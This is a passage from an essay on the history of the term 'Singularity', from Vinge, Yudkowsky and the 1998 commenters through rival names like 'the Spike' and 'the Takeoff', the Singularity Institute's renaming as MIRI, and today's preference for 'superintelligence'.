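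As a teenager, Yudkowsky put the question of whether a superintelligence would be safe on the far side of the Singularity, so he felt no need to examine it. He later decided that a superintelligence built without great care would probably kill everyone, and he has spent most of his career on that question. One teenager's messages are a small sample, but they support the complaint that the idea of a Singularity discourages inquiry better than anything the critics wrote in 1998. It is harder to show that the name was at fault, because Yudkowsky believed that greater minds would quickly solve every problem, and someone who had never heard the word "Singularity" could believe that too.

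### The Rapture of the nerds

Brin, another of the 1998 commenters, saw the Singularity as part of a long tradition of hoping that people can reach a higher state of being. For most of history people had pursued this through prayer, good conduct or mental discipline. In the twentieth century some turned to knowledge and skill instead, and Brin's examples were Marxists, Freudians, eugenicists, and enthusiasts for nuclear power and space colonies. He called this "techno-transcendentalism" and observed that it often comes with contempt for ordinary society, which is often unkind to nerds. He still thought a Singularity highly likely, because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". Weapons of mass destruction were spreading, so humanity needed to become wiser quickly. This is a reason to hope for a Singularity rather than evidence that one is likely, so his argument is itself an example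 of the hopeful thinking he had described.

Vinge suspected that he himself had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met some inner need, and he thought any researcher who denied having such a bias was at least self-deceiving. He also noticed how moved he was by Yudkowsky's comments, which presented the Singularity as both good and nearly inevitable. He warned that many successful ideologies have made both claims, whether or not they were true, but added that the claims are sometimes true.

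The best-known version of the comparison is the phrase "the rapture of the nerds". Many evangelical Christians believe that in the Rapture, near the end of the world, Christ will take believers up to heaven. Ken MacLeod, a Scottish science-fiction writer, used almost the same words in his novel *The Cassini Division* (1998). Shalizi's review, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, quotes them as "the Rapture for nerds". MacLeod's narrator, Ellen May Ngwethu, is mocking the Outwarders, people who in the novel really did leave their bodies for machines.

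Doctorow and Stross later took the phrase as the title of a novel they wrote together. *Argosy Magazine (with Charlie Stross)*, a page on Doctorow's website, says they "nicked" it from MacLeod. But in an online discussion of the book, *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), Stross said MacLeod had told him he got it from somewhere else, though Stross could not remember where. MacLeod made the phrase famous, but its origin remains uncertain.

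The people mocked by the joke also told it. Williams (1999), in *On our way to the technorapture*, a review for the business magazine *Red Herring*, reported that Extropians jokingly called the coming changes "the technorapture". Stross said he would find it "kind of cool" if the Rapture of the Nerds happened tomorrow. But in an interview that Canavan (2008) quotes, he complained that other writers had misunderstood Vinge's idea and turned the Singularity into "magic pixie dust" that could do anything in a story.

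In a 2007 essay that sorts believers into three schools, Yudkowsky objected to a "dreaded fourth meaning", which he named Apocalyptism. It is the impression left on someone who reads a blog post about a newspaper article about the Singularity, picks up none of the three theses, and concludes that some crazy nerds expect something huge but unspecified to happen. None of the three schools holds this view, and he was right that mocking it refutes none of them. Whether machines can design better machines doesn't depend on why their designers want them to.

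Yet some readers responded to the idea as a religion. Meghan O'Gieblyn grew up in a Christian sect whose pastors kept announcing new dates for the Rapture. In "God in the Machine", an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin School, she recalls carrying a book by Kurzweil everywhere in her backpack, afraid that someone would see it, as if it were "a secret gospel". Looking back, she finds it strange that she was not more sceptical. The comparison fits Kurzweil's readers best, because in his book he promises them an incorruptible body and an escape from death, whereas Good promises nothing in his argument about machines.

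The shared name made it easy to miss this difference. The science journalist John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, and he admits in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, published in Scientific American, that the interview went badly because he had wrongly assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil.

### Spikes, transcensions and takeoffs

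Chislenko's Concept Horizon and More's Surge were attempts to correct the idea itself, while others more or less accepted it and only wanted a better label.

Broderick chose "the Spike" for his 1997 book because an exponential curve looks like one on a graph of progress against time. In the 1998 comments, Peter McCluskey suggested "the transcendence" or "the transcension". He thought the Singularity was useful for getting people to expect change to follow an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. But he thought the word's mathematical associations tempted people with apocalyptic leanings to expect a square wave, which jumps instantly from one level to another. Vinge liked "the transcendence" because it did not suggest infinity, though he thought its greatest weakness might be its association with religion. Sandberg had already used "Transcension" for the version of the idea he found most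 like a faith.

Brad Templeton, an internet entrepreneur who had published an electronic edition of Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, asked his blog's readers for a better name. In *We need a better word than "Singularity"*, Templeton (2004) complained that the term is wrong for people who know the mathematics and meaningless to people who do not. He wanted a name that conveyed both acceleration and a blind corner, which nobody can see around until they get there. His readers proposed "technological phase change", "the tipping point" and "the Emergence". Broderick rejected "the Curtain" and "the Wall" because neither conveys acceleration, and proposed "the Spike".

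Four years later, Templeton (2008) recommended a name of his own, "the Takeoff", in *Better word than "singularity"*. He argued that everyone knows what a takeoff is, that nobody would take the word literally, and that it suggests accelerating suddenly and leaving the ground for a new realm. Students of the subject already spoke of hard and soft takeoffs. He dismissed "the Spike" as plain wrong, since a spike goes up and comes straight down again, but admitted that his own word might be too mild.

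None of these names replaced the old one. Each describes a single feature, such as the steep curve, the change in human nature or the sudden departure, so anyone who adopted one had to give up the other things that "Singularity" could mean. People also already knew the old word, so anyone using a new name first had to explain that it meant the Singularity. Fifteen years after his book, Broderick was still writing of "a Singularity" and adding that this was "what I have called the Spike". In 2006 a reader who, as an Esperantist, had some experience of trying to change what people say warned Templeton that the current term was already well established.

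That reader also liked the capital letter and the definite article: "not a singularity, but The Singularity". Templeton disliked them, with good reason, because he thought the capital letter implied that there would be only one. He counted the arrival of language as an earlier singularity, since no amount of explanation would let a creature without speech enjoy poetry, and he thought there might be more in the future.

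### The institute, the book and the university

Some people had chosen the word partly because they expected it to spread easily. In November 1996, in a message that Finney quoted to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky proposed a pamphlet to introduce outsiders to the Singularity. He expected the idea to spread faster than Extropian culture because it was smaller, easier to remember and easier to grasp. According to a reply the next day from a member who signed as Twirlip of Greymist, he wanted the pamphlet to avoid the word "Extropian" where possible, to present the idea without "the cult phenomenon".

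Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. Ray Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005, against Brad Templeton's advice about the title. Templeton thought the title made people more attached to the term. The institute held a Singularity Summit every year from 2006 to 2012, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

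Kurzweil also founded Singularity University with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. The company teaches executives and entrepreneurs about fast-improving technologies, and it held its first classes in 2009. Ten years earlier, Williams had suggested that "Extropianism Lite" might come into vogue in about ten years, as punk fashions had reached the shopping malls. Much of the curriculum dealt with business and social problems that people could work on immediately, without a greater-than-human mind.

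Singularity University and the Singularity Institute had nearly the same name but did quite different things. In December 2012 the university acquired the Singularity Summit from the institute, which agreed to change its own name and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2013) gave avoiding "brand confusion" as the reason. *The Singularity Wars*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that the university bought the whole "Singularity" brand, and praises both organisations for settling the matter with money and without squabbling. The post reports that graduates said "I was at Singularity last week", as they might of Harvard, and concludes that it was time to stop using the word.

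The institute had other reasons to be glad of the change. MIRI's 2013 newsletter, *Greetings From The Executive Director*, reports market research in which researchers said they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". The new name did not describe the institute's work in detail, which the research suggested was an advantage. Some supporters had wanted to keep the old name. One argued in *Suggest alternate names for the Singularity Institute*, another LessWrong discussion, that it attracted clever people who were comfortable with strange ideas and liked to think about the far future. But in 2013 the institute was also shifting from public outreach to mathematical research, so it needed to attract mathematicians more than futurists.

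### What people say in 2025 and 2026

Bostrom set the word "singularity" aside in *Superintelligence*, which came out the year after the institute changed its name. Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* (2020), a hostile essay, credits him with moving the intelligence explosion from science fiction into mainstream academic and popular discussion. Its title still applies the word to Bostrom, who had done the most to discuss the subject in other terms, which shows how little control people have over their labels.

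Researchers now mostly use the narrower terms superintelligence, intelligence explosion and "takeoff", which is the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. Forethought's economists write about intelligence explosions. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, has a separate takeoff forecast with estimates of how many months each stage would last. Templeton's word "takeoff" has therefore caught on, but as a name for the transition rather than the whole phenomenon.

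Company leaders favour "superintelligence" too, and some have used it in the names of their organisations. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, named his next company Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. "Singularity" is still used mainly in public announcements, such as those of Altman and Musk, in Kurzweil's titles and among his admirers. Hassabis and Amodei are warier of the term.

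The name also survives among critics. The philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley. The first E stands for Extropianism and the S for Singularitarianism. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* questions whether the label is informative. The acronym encourages readers to assume that anyone who holds one of the beliefs holds them all, which is the same mistake Horgan made.

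### Dropping the word or keeping it

The novelist Ramez Naam argued for dropping the name in a 2014 debate with the futurist George Dvorsky. *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity* starts from a *Popular Science* article that had called the Singularity a faith-based initiative. Naam thought machines more intelligent than people were possible but a long way off. He objected that a singularity means dividing by zero, so people who do not expect infinity should stop using the word.

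That objection would also rule out many other metaphors, but Naam had a stronger objection. People offer the Singularity as the answer to ill health, climate change and poverty without saying how it would help. A specific claim is easier to question. If someone says that AI will design a cheap vaccine for malaria by 2035, a listener can ask who will test it, who will make it and what happens if the trials fail. The claim that the Singularity will take care of malaria gives the listener nothing specific to ask about. Stross's complaint about pixie dust in fiction applies here too.

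Dvorsky, who had come to defend the idea, agreed that it was time to retire the term. He said that it describes what people don't know, and that a picture of the future was slowly coming into focus. He suggested "Machine Intelligence Explosion" and "Superintelligent Digital Ecologies" instead. But Vinge chose the word to describe that lack of knowledge, and someone who shares his worry still needs a name for it. "Superintelligence" is not a substitute, because it refers to the machine and not to anyone's inability to see past it.

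The newer words are also becoming ambiguous. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta promised "personal superintelligence", an assistant that would help people pursue their own goals and would see what they see through their glasses. That October the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, by which it meant systems that would outperform all humans at essentially every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that such systems can be developed safely and the public strongly supports doing so. A person could want Zuckerberg's assistant and sign the statement without contradiction. Since "superintelligence" has acquired two meanings so quickly, giving up "Singularity" will not by itself end the confusion, because people promoting or opposing a technology will adapt any word to their purposes.

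In 1996, someone signing as Twirlip of Greymist modestly defended the name "Singularity" as a poetic term, no more rigorously accurate than "sunrise" and "sunset". The word "sunrise" misleads nobody, because everyone knows that the Sun does not rise. Almanacs also define sunrise exactly, as the moment when the upper edge of the Sun appears on the horizon, and print the time to the minute. People who believed that the Sun went round the Earth could have used the same tables. Musk and LeCun had no such shared definition of the Singularity.
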